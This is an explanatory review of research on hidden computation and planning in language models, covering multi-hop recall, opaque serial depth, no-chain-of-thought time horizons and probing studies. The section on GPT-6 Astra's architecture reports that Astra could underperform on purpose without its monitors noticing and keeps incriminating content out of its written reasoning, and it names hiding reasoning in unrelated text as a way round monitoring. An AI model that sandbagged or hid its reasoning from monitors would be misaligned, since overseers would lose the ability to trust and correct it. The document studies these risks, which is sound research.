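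Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models resolve the facts in order. They studied two-, three- and four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older open model, had answered correctly. To read a hidden state, they inserted it into another prompt that gets the model to describe whatever is at the insertion point. The table gives the average layer at which an entity first became readable in Llama.

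| Hops in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as the usual account predicts. On four-hop questions, the answer appears before the bridge entities, so the model can't have derived it from them. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, some from the end of the chain, and that attention in later layers selects the answer.

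Guessing could produce the same pattern, because the end of a question may suggest a popular answer whatever the subject is. Liu and colleagues required the model to know the single facts and answer the full question, but unlike the test by Yang and colleagues, this doesn't exclude lucky guesses. An answer that is readable early may also have little influence on the output. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the question strongly affected GPT-J's answers. In Llama, it had much less effect than disturbing the subject, so Llama, the stronger model, seems to depend less on early guesses.

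### Planning or only execution

Even when a model goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin, it isn't planning in the minimal sense, because it writes no words before "Austin" that a plan could shape. It is closer to executing a plan already contained in the question, which names both relations and determines their order. The model hardly has to keep track of its progress, because each layer can work on what the earlier ones have produced. If the model has stored the combination as a single relation, as Llama may have done for films and directors' birth years, it retrieves the answer in one step instead of executing two.

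Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts leave more to the model because they don't name the steps. The model has to infer from ten pairs of words that it should find an opposite and translate it, which it could do in either order. Someone who defines planning as setting the steps in advance might count this as planning. To support that claim, researchers would need to find a representation of the whole procedure that exists before the first step and controls both steps. The patching experiment gives a hint of something like this. The researchers inserted a hidden state from a prompt whose second step was translation into German, and this made both a German answer and a Spanish one more likely. The hidden state may have carried an instruction to translate into German, or it may have carried only the German word.

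Two-hop questions could also test for planning in the minimal sense if a word before the answer depended on it. For example, the answer to the prompt "In the country where Haruki Murakami was born, the monarch is" is "an emperor", because Murakami was born in Japan. For someone born in Spain, it would be "a king". To choose "an" for the right reason, the model would have to combine the two facts before writing the article. If suppressing its representation of "emperor" made it write "a" instead, the composed answer would have influenced the choice of article. But a model could also write "a Japanese emperor", which would show that it had combined the facts without showing that it had done so before choosing the article.

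## How many facts can a model combine before it writes anything?

Each extra link in a question adds a lookup that needs the result of the one before. For example, the question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the number of moons of the planet named after the Roman god of war?" requires three lookups. The planet is Mars, Mars has two moons, and element number 2 is helium. Suppose a model has 30 layers and needs 12 of them for each lookup. It finds Mars by layer 12 and the two moons by layer 24, but it would need 36 layers to reach helium. If it can first write "Mars has two moons", the last lookup starts from the first layer, with "two" already in the text.

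The same limit on dependent steps applies to planning that a model doesn't write down. If each part of a plan depends on the part before, the model has to work through all of them before it writes the next token, or else write down an intermediate result. It could still represent ten later words in parallel in one layer, or recall a whole plan that it learned in training, because neither requires many dependent steps.

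### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. The paper measures this length in elementary operations rather than layers, because "layer" can mean anything from one multiplication to a whole attention block. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a simple function to a single number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as a single step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since the system can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

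Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two steps and applies the function, which makes four. The output takes three, because it needs no function at the end. The depth is therefore

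$$2 + 4 + 3 = 9.$$

Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise this only to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

If the network runs ten times, taking each output as its next input, it can do 90 operations in a row. If people can read and understand every output, the opaque serial depth is still 9, because no hidden stretch is longer than one run. But if the network passes on numbers that nobody can interpret, the opaque serial depth can be as high as 90. Written reasoning lets a model do many more operations in a row without increasing its opaque serial depth.

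Formally, the depth of the function $f$ that a network computes is

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of elementary operations that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from an input to an output. Without a limit on the size of the circuit, a giant lookup table like Block's conversation machine could make the depth of almost any system look small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Finding the shallowest such circuit is usually intractable, so they calculate an upper bound from the network's own design. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is

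$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, so even a very long text adds only about 3 per cent.

We can't convert this figure into a number of facts, because a single lookup may take hundreds of operations and a trained model may use only part of its depth. But the bound does limit what a model can do in one forward pass. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, where each action leads to different situations with certain probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan much within a forward pass. The theory is about problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out short plans or good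 rules of thumb.

### Chains of real facts

In practice, models manage only a few links. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used real facts from Wikidata to build questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The chains had up to six links. They turned off written reasoning and used a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. They also discarded chains in which Wikidata directly connected two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. This removes some shortcuts, but it is a weaker precaution than the document search by Yang and colleagues.

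In another condition, the prompt used an invented name for every entity and stated the facts among 16 other chains with the same relations. The table compares the two conditions for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

| Links | Facts in the prompt, Kimi | Facts from memory, all three models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 81% | At most 12% |
| 6 | 29% | 2–6% |

The models could answer every single-fact question, so forgotten facts can't explain their low scores from memory. A constant risk of failure at each join doesn't seem to be enough to explain them either. A two-link question has one join and a four-link question has three. If the best model succeeded at each join 64 per cent of the time, it should have answered about 26 per cent of the four-link questions (0.64³), but none of the three models got above 12 per cent. We would expect this shortfall if each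 lookup used up layers that the next one needed, although the longer chains may also have contained harder combinations.

When the facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't have to find them in its weights, but there is still a limit to how many it can combine before it writes anything. When the prompt used real names, so that the models could draw on both the prompt and their weights, they correctly answered 36 to 71 per cent of the six-link questions. The top score is about twice the sum of the best scores from each source alone. A model that partly remembers a film's director can probably find the right line in the prompt more easily, and real names also make it easier to guess.

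Two-hop problems can also differ greatly in difficulty. Detkov and colleagues gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections and asked for a point exactly two connections from a given start. The same three models that had combined two facts from the prompt perfectly succeeded only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. In this task, the model has to choose among several paths and check that no shorter path leads to the same point.

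A model could compensate for missing depth with size, but at a high price. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* compares the two for a transformer with a single layer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) considers $N$ entities and $R$ relations, with questions of $k$ links. Without written reasoning, one solution needs embeddings whose length grows as

$$R^k \log N.$$

With ten relations, each extra link makes the embeddings ten times as long. The other solution is a feed-forward network whose width grows with $N \times R$, or roughly one unit per fact. If the model can write each intermediate result, embeddings that grow as $R \log N + k$ are enough, and the same single layer can handle any number of links.

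Large models have many layers, but they don't automatically learn to use them to combine facts before writing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained networks from scratch and asked them simple two-link questions about birth years, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Most scored close to that. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50 per cent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of other text came with the question.

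### Measuring hidden computation in human time

Another way to measure what a model can do without writing is to ask how long the same tasks take people. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, used a large collection of benchmarks for this, including mathematics, puzzles, programming and detecting sabotage. For most of them, the model has to answer in a single forward pass. The researchers correct the scores for guessing and fit a curve that relates success to the time a person would need. It has the form

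$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the human time and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the predicted success rate is 50 per cent, so $h$ is called the 50 per cent time horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under one minute to 62 minutes.

The same method ran into trouble with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37 benchmarks. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve was almost flat, with $b$ at about 0.28. On such a curve, a task twice as long as the horizon is only about five percentage points harder:

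$$p(2h) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{0.28}} \approx 0.45.$$

Small changes in the scores move the horizon a long way. The 95 per cent interval began at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper bound.

To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the horizon down to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave an estimate of about 9 minutes. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely, and warn that a reliable figure will require new, longer tasks.

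The upper end of that range depends on made-up scores for ten imaginary benchmarks, a number the researchers chose to balance the ten that Astra had nearly solved. With only three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the range would have run from 10 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody has shown that Astra would fail every task of more than two hours, and its range overlaps with that of GPT-5.5. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of progress. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. On one task of following chains of lookups, the score rose from 63 to 100 per cent, and Astra made no mistakes even with ten links.

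A horizon in human time also doesn't measure how many steps the model takes in sequence. People need a long time for a page of arithmetic partly because they do one small calculation after another, while a network can do many at once. In one check from the same work, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt. The numbers gave Astra no useful information, but its score in competition mathematics still rose by about 12 points, from 77 per cent. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. By the formula of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, lengthening the text barely changes the serial depth, so much of the gain must come from more parallel computation.

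### Adding links to one question

Chains of facts are a better test of sequential steps. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol were told to answer 24 newly written questions immediately. Most of the questions were chains of facts, and each model made 540 attempts. The software reported no reasoning tokens, and the replies contained no visible reasoning. The questions were new and odd, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

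Four of the questions were versions of the same chain. The shortest names a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The second version identifies the capital by a river instead of naming it, the third identifies that river by another city, and the fourth identifies that city by a scientist born there.

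| Starting point | Steps | Attempts | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 3 | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| A river | 4 | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on the river | 5 | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| A scientist born in that city | 6 | 20 | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 per cent is only four answers and could easily be chance. The last drop is harder to explain that way, because asking for one extra fact, where the scientist was born, cut Astra's success rate by about two thirds. He is very famous, and Astra can surely recall his birthplace. With 20 attempts the true rate could be between about 6 and 44 per cent, but even 44 is well below 62. Astra seems to have had no capacity left for another lookup.

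However, this is only one chain, and repeating a question 50 times doesn't show how the models would do on others. Difficulty also depended on more than the number of steps. Another question went from a flag to a country, its national drink, the grain used to make it, and finally a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain. Astra got this right every time, and Sol got it right 5 per cent of the time. These facts are more familiar than the name of an airport, and a model may be able to take some of the steps at once, or skip one. Astra seems able to combine more facts silently than Sol, perhaps four or five compared with two or three, but we shouldn't treat these as fixed limits.

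### What is known about Astra's architecture

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the controversy that followed, gives the example of a network that runs its four layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so it has a depth of eight layers with the weights of only four.

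OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, doesn't give the number of loops or layers. In a Fortune article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If the report is accurate, they confirmed that Astra loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, doesn't mention looping. Estimates of three or four loops, or of 180 layers in total, are guesses by outsiders.

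Kahn also writes that looping leaves part of Astra's chain of thought unexpressed in natural language. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, but the model can still write out its reasoning in tokens. A looped network is no more opaque than an ordinary network of the same depth. The greater worry is that looping makes depth easier to increase. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true if OpenAI could increase the number of loops later.

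Looping might explain why Astra does better than Sol on chains of facts, since the reused layers can look up a fact on the second pass. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), small looped networks solved longer chains with more loops, up to 25 links after ten loops. But Astra probably differs from Sol in size and training too, and nobody outside OpenAI can run it without the loops.

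Greater depth of any kind might be enough. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the tests of open models in *Think Fast* suggested that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the time horizon. On that estimate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by

$$2^{\log 2 / \log 1.3} \approx 6.2,$$

which would take GPT-5.5's three minutes to about 19. This agrees surprisingly well with the rough estimate for Astra, but we shouldn't read much into it. The open models differed in more than their number of layers, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 and not with GPT-5.5.

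### Longer chains and hidden plans

Longer chains are evidence of more sequential computation, but not by themselves of planning, because the question about the airport, like the one about Dallas, already sets out the steps. The model may not even take all six steps, since, as Liu and colleagues note, it may have stored several relations as one.

Planning may need the same capacity, though. A system that chooses a chess move by considering the reply and then its own next move has to work out each position from the previous one, unless it has learned a shortcut. Some benchmarks in the time-horizon tests are closer to this than fact chains are. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 78 per cent of the chess puzzles, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-5.5. It improved from 37 to 70 per cent on the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning, which involves moving coloured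 balls between pegs to reach a given arrangement. But it gained only 6 points on sudoku, and it still solved just 15 per cent of KenKen puzzles, which combine a number grid with arithmetic.

These gains don't show that Astra planned its answers, since a good first move can also come from learned patterns, as in the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. But the uneven results are evidence against the idea that Astra has simply gained hidden steps it can use for any task.

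A model can also keep a hidden plan for much longer than it takes to compute. It could reach a conclusion before writing its first word and keep it available for a whole paragraph. But it couldn't extend the plan indefinitely without writing something down, because each step that depends on the last needs a higher layer, and the model eventually runs out of layers.

Readers may not recognise what the model writes down as part of a plan. When measuring opaque serial depth, a written token counts as a break in the hidden computation only if people can understand what it contributes, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is a matter of judgement. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI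 found no sign that Astra was concealing reasoning inside unrelated text, which would be the most direct way around the limit on hidden computation.

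## Do traces of later text in the hidden state show planning?

If a model works out part of its answer before writing it, its hidden states should contain traces of that part. Researchers have looked for such traces by trying to predict later text from an earlier hidden state, and they often succeed. But text has many regularities, so information that helps predict the next token often helps predict later ones too. A trace of later text could therefore come from a plan or just be a side effect of predicting the next token well.

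### Reading later tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single hidden state of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reveals about the tokens after the next one. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". It predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", which might also contain information about "York". To test this, they copied that hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised to bring out such information. They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model predicted "York" next.

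With hidden states from the middle layers, the prediction matched GPT-J's original continuation more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline based only on token-pair frequencies. The researchers chose only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was easier to predict than average. In the second run, GPT-J received "New" as well as the copied state, so part of the success comes from GPT-J having learned what usually follows "New". Linear predictors given only the hidden state were considerably less accurate.

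Predictions of the token after next were right 26 per cent of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent of the time when that probability was above 90 per cent. Later tokens were thus easiest to read where the text was most predictable. In the Madison Square Garden example, we would expect "York" to be readable even in a model that computed only what it needed to predict the next token. The model has to identify the city to predict "New", and the city's name also includes the token that follows.

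### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for such traces. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only for later tokens. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes features to predict the next token, like the identity of the city, that also happen to be useful for later ones.

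Ordinary training encourages both. Let $\theta_i$ be the network's weights as it uses them at token $i$ (the numbers are the same at every token), and let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction it makes at token $j$. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is the sum

$$\nabla L = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} L_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ reward the computation at each token for improving the prediction made there, while the terms with $j > i$ reward it for improving later predictions, which encourages pre-caching.

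Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms with $j > i$, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, so it can use any breadcrumbs it finds there. But training never rewards the computation at one token for helping with another. The myopia gap is the amount by which such a model predicts worse:

$$\text{myopia gap} = L_{\text{myopic}} - L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

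If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be close to zero.

The researchers first tried this on a task that they had designed to require pre-caching. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10 x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n.$$

The network only has to repeat $x_n$ when the switch is off, but when it is on, the network has to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs, each multiplied by ten. A network this small can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch is on.

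The ordinary model learned to do this. After its first layer, a linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where the network did not yet need it. The probe could not have computed the sine from $x_n$, because the two are almost uncorrelated. With the switch on 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model had a normalised error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Even with the switch on only 1 per cent of the time, the ordinary model computed the sines in advance, although each had a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

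On ordinary text, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's architecture on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The last column of the table converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
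| Ordinary, but sees only the latest token | 5.33 | 0.5% |

Seeing the earlier text lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model got 1.93 of this reduction (94 per cent), although its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. It even did better than the ordinary model on the first few tokens of a text, then fell behind because it lacked the information the ordinary model had prepared. The researchers also trained a model only to predict the next token while it read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help with later ones.

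Pre-caching became more important in larger models. Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. The models had ordinary training before the myopic training, so they may have kept some of their pre-caching, and the true gap could be larger. Even the largest model tested is very small by current standards.

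Wu and colleagues also found signs that models rely on pre-caching when they compute on uninformative filler tokens. This makes sense because little of a model's computation at a filler token can help it predict the next filler token. Pre-caching may also explain why adding a string of numbers after the prompt improved GPT-6 Astra's mathematics scores.

But pre-caching differs from planning. The network that computes sines in advance produces values that may be useful later, but it doesn't represent anything it will output later, and it often never uses the sines.

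Breadcrumbs can be part of a plan. When a model writes "an" because it already represents "accountant", the representation helps with the next token, so even myopic training would encourage it. The same is true of any plan at the moment it shapes a word. A small myopia gap is therefore evidence against plans that a model forms well before they affect what it writes, but not against the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen describe. For example, a model would be pre-caching if it settled on a rhyme at the start of a line whose first three words would be the same whatever the rhyme was.

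### Where features come from

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are not the only possible sources of such traces. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal for any hidden state into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at that position, and the pre-cached part from later predictions that use the hidden state. The shared part comes from computations that bypass this hidden state, but it can still affect what the hidden state contains because the network uses the same weights at every position. For example, a network might learn to track which team has the ball because this helps it predict some words in a match report. It will then probably also represent the team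 at a comma, even if no prediction uses that information from there.

To find out which signal produced a feature, the researchers train a model and use a probe to find the feature's direction $w$. They then repeat the training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step, they measure how much each signal reduces the difference between the feature's current value and its value in the finished model,

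$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot h_{\text{current}} - w \cdot h_{\text{finished}}\right)^2,$$

and they add up these contributions over the whole of training.

They applied this method to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, although they may matter later. Probes could read these squares from the hidden states too, though less well than the others. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for each signal's contribution. Positive numbers mean that the signal helped the network represent the squares.

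| Signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, pre-caching contributed a little and the shared signal probably contributed more. Much of the information about the future in a hidden state may therefore be a by-product of what the network has learned to do at other positions.

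Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on simple children's stories, and pre-caching mattered far more than it did for Wu and colleagues. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, which correspond to average probabilities of 3.7 and 8.0 per cent for the correct token. This gap of 0.76 in loss is about six times the gap for GPT-2, so model size can't be the only factor. The two groups used different texts, and it isn't clear what else explains the discrepancy.

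The losses show that these models predicted the stories much better with pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues conclude that models need pre-caching to generate coherent text, but a model can predict other people's stories poorly and still write a coherent one of its own. The features they examined also suggest that pre-caching has a limited role. Parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from the direct signal, while pre-caching mattered for a feature that recorded how far into the story a passage was.

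Retraining a large model is very expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers used an approximation. They suppressed one feature at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + \ldots}{d_1}$$

Here $d_1$ is the change in the model's prediction of the next token, $d_2$ the change for the token after that, and so on. A feature with a high $Q$ mainly affects later tokens, which suggests pre-caching. Features with a very high or very low $Q$ were more often about programming code or other formal structure.

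Rofin and colleagues trained linear predictors to read tokens up to five places ahead from a hidden state, then checked which features the predictors relied on. The higher a feature's $Q$, the less it tended to contribute, at every distance they tested. If pre-caching explained why later tokens are readable in advance, features with a high $Q$ should have contributed the most. The researchers regard this result as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that the ability to read later tokens doesn't come from implicit planning.

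The evidence for breadcrumbs is good, at least over short distances. A feature that matters only 50 tokens later could have a high $Q$ without helping to predict the next five. But the conclusion about planning doesn't follow. A feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" is a clear case of planning in the minimal sense, yet it tends to have a low $Q$ because it has a large effect on the next token. A predictor trained on all kinds of text also learns mostly from common regularities, so plans that a model forms only occasionally would barely affect the result.

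### From tokens to whole answers

Five tokens rarely cover more than a phrase. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict properties of whole answers from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used small neural networks as probes and tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base versions.

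Two of the properties were numbers: the length of the answer and the number of steps the model would take to solve a mathematics problem. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values for Qwen2-7B, where 1 would mean the probe put all the answers in the right order. For the last column, the researchers trained the probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another.

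| Property | Model | Same collection | Another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Chat | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Length | Base | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning steps | Chat | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning steps | Base | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The other four properties were categories. The probes predicted which of four types of animal the model would introduce into a story, and which of five options it would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also predicted whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether it would judge a factual claim correctly. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for the animals, 20 per cent for the options and 50 per cent for the last two. The probes did clearly better than chance in both chat and base models.

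Dong and colleagues call this response planning. They knew that a probe can succeed through a shortcut. For example, if a model answers some questions in French and others in English, a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language. They therefore asked the model for an analysis before its final choice so that the first word wouldn't reveal the choice, but the prompt could still reveal it.

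### How much the prompt alone would predict

A person who saw only the prompts could predict many of these properties. The question "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a date. Another prompt describes a farm with 60 mango trees and five fewer than half as many coconut trees, and asks for the total, which takes about three steps to work out. A multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the options include "populated areas", the likely answer.

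The hidden state can't contain more information about the answer than the prompt does, because the network computes it from the prompt. In these experiments, the prompt also determined the entire answer, because the model always wrote its most probable token. Probes are instead useful for testing how much of the work of finding the answer the model has already done. A crossword clue determines its solution, but a simple classifier can't read the solution off the clue. If a probe can read it from the hidden state, the network has probably solved the clue. To measure how much work the model has done, researchers would have to compare the probe with one that gets the same prompt without the model's own computation, for example through the hidden states of a different model. Dong and colleagues compare their probes only with random guessing, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from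 the model's preparation.

Always choosing the most probable token can also make an answer look more settled than it is. Suppose random sampling from the same prompt produced a parrot in 60 per cent of stories and an owl in 40 per cent. The hidden state before the first word would be the same each time, so no probe could predict the animal correctly in more than 60 per cent of the stories. That state would make a parrot more likely, but it wouldn't determine the animal.

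Some of the properties are also poor candidates for a plan. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, so a probe that predicts correctness is probably detecting the question's difficulty or the model's uncertainty. Length can follow from content, since an explanation of five causes will be longer than an explanation of one even if the model never represents the length. The final choice and the animal are better candidates. On an easy multiple-choice question, the model may compute the answer before it starts explaining, as it might with a chain of two or three facts. The answer would then be a hidden conclusion, but it would be a plan only if the model shaped the explanation to lead up to it.

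The researchers also applied their probes at later points in the answers. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the models outline the answer, then concentrate on the next few words and finally return to the overall plan. But they had trained the probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, and the model may represent this information differently while writing. The rise at the end may only mean that the text so far makes the outcome obvious. A plan could also stay in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, where attention can read it, without appearing in those in the middle of the answer.

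When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions. The researchers infer that the models encode more of a plan than they can report. However, the probes were trained on many examples of each model's answer lengths, while the models were given at most a few.

### Planning horizon and unused alternatives

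Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe to predict a particular property. They use another network to compress groups of hidden states into a limited number of codes, and then measure the mutual information between the codes:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Code $A$ summarises the hidden states over the whole prompt, and code $B$ summarises the final hidden state from which the model chooses some later token. The mutual information between them is zero if knowing $A$ reveals nothing about $B$, and it grows as each code predicts the other better. If it falls quickly as the later token gets further from the prompt, the early computation is only weakly related to later choices.

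The researchers trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, and the information about later text fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second, the prompt listed the connections between numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2, such as 1–11–8–2. On routes with two intermediate points, like this one, the prompt's hidden states carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. On routes with four, the information stayed comparatively high throughout.

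So how far ahead the early computation reaches seems to depend on the task. The result for short routes might mean that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that the later point may be less uncertain, and they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The model can still read the list of connections when it writes the later points, so the two codes could be related because both depend on that list, even if the model works out each point only as it writes it.

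The researchers also looked for traces of routes that the model didn't take. Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. For problems the model solved, they compared how much information the prompt's hidden states carried about the unused correct route and about the decoy. They did this for models trained to predict the next token and for models trained to predict several tokens at once.

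| Route | Training | Information, unused route ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

This is a better comparison than random guessing, because the prompt contains both the correct routes and the decoy. Ratios above 1 suggest that the models had begun to distinguish the correct routes from the decoy before they wrote anything, although the difference was modest on long routes.

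It is less clear whether the models weighed the two correct routes against each other. They may have found both at once and written one, with the other left over in the hidden states. These small models had learned only to find routes, so a general language model may not do the same with two possible arguments or two story endings. In a small model trained on web text, the researchers found that information about the next tokens was strongest in the last layers and at the most recent positions, with some in earlier text.

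### What needs an intervention

Decoding can show when information about later text becomes available, but the model may not use that information. Ma and Rui's patching of couplets suggests this. Pal and colleagues also intervened on the model, copying a hidden state into another run. Their experiment showed that GPT-J can use the information when nothing else in the prompt supplies it, but it didn't show how much GPT-J relies on that hidden state in the original text.

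Dong and colleagues leave causal experiments to future work, but their story task would suit one. In one example, the model continues a story about a car named Dependable with "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". Suppose researchers changed the hidden state at the end of the prompt until a probe predicted an owl. If the model still wrote about a parrot, it wasn't relying on the information the probe used. If it wrote the same words up to "a chatty" and then "owl", the hidden state determined the animal but didn't affect the words before it. But if it wrote "As night fell over the highway, an old owl", the earlier words would fit the new animal, as we would expect if the model had planned for it.

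Even this last result could mislead, because the researchers might have strengthened a general idea of night, which made both the darkness and the owl more likely. They would have to show that the earlier words depended on the owl itself, for example by replacing it with a bat, which is also nocturnal but takes "a" instead of "an".

Researchers could use the route-finding models to test whether unused alternatives matter. They could first suppress the representation of the route that a model was about to take. If the model then usually took the other correct route, they could suppress the representations of both routes in a second run. A model that had kept the second route in reserve should then fail, whereas one that worked out a new route as it wrote might still succeed.

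## Does the model choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it?

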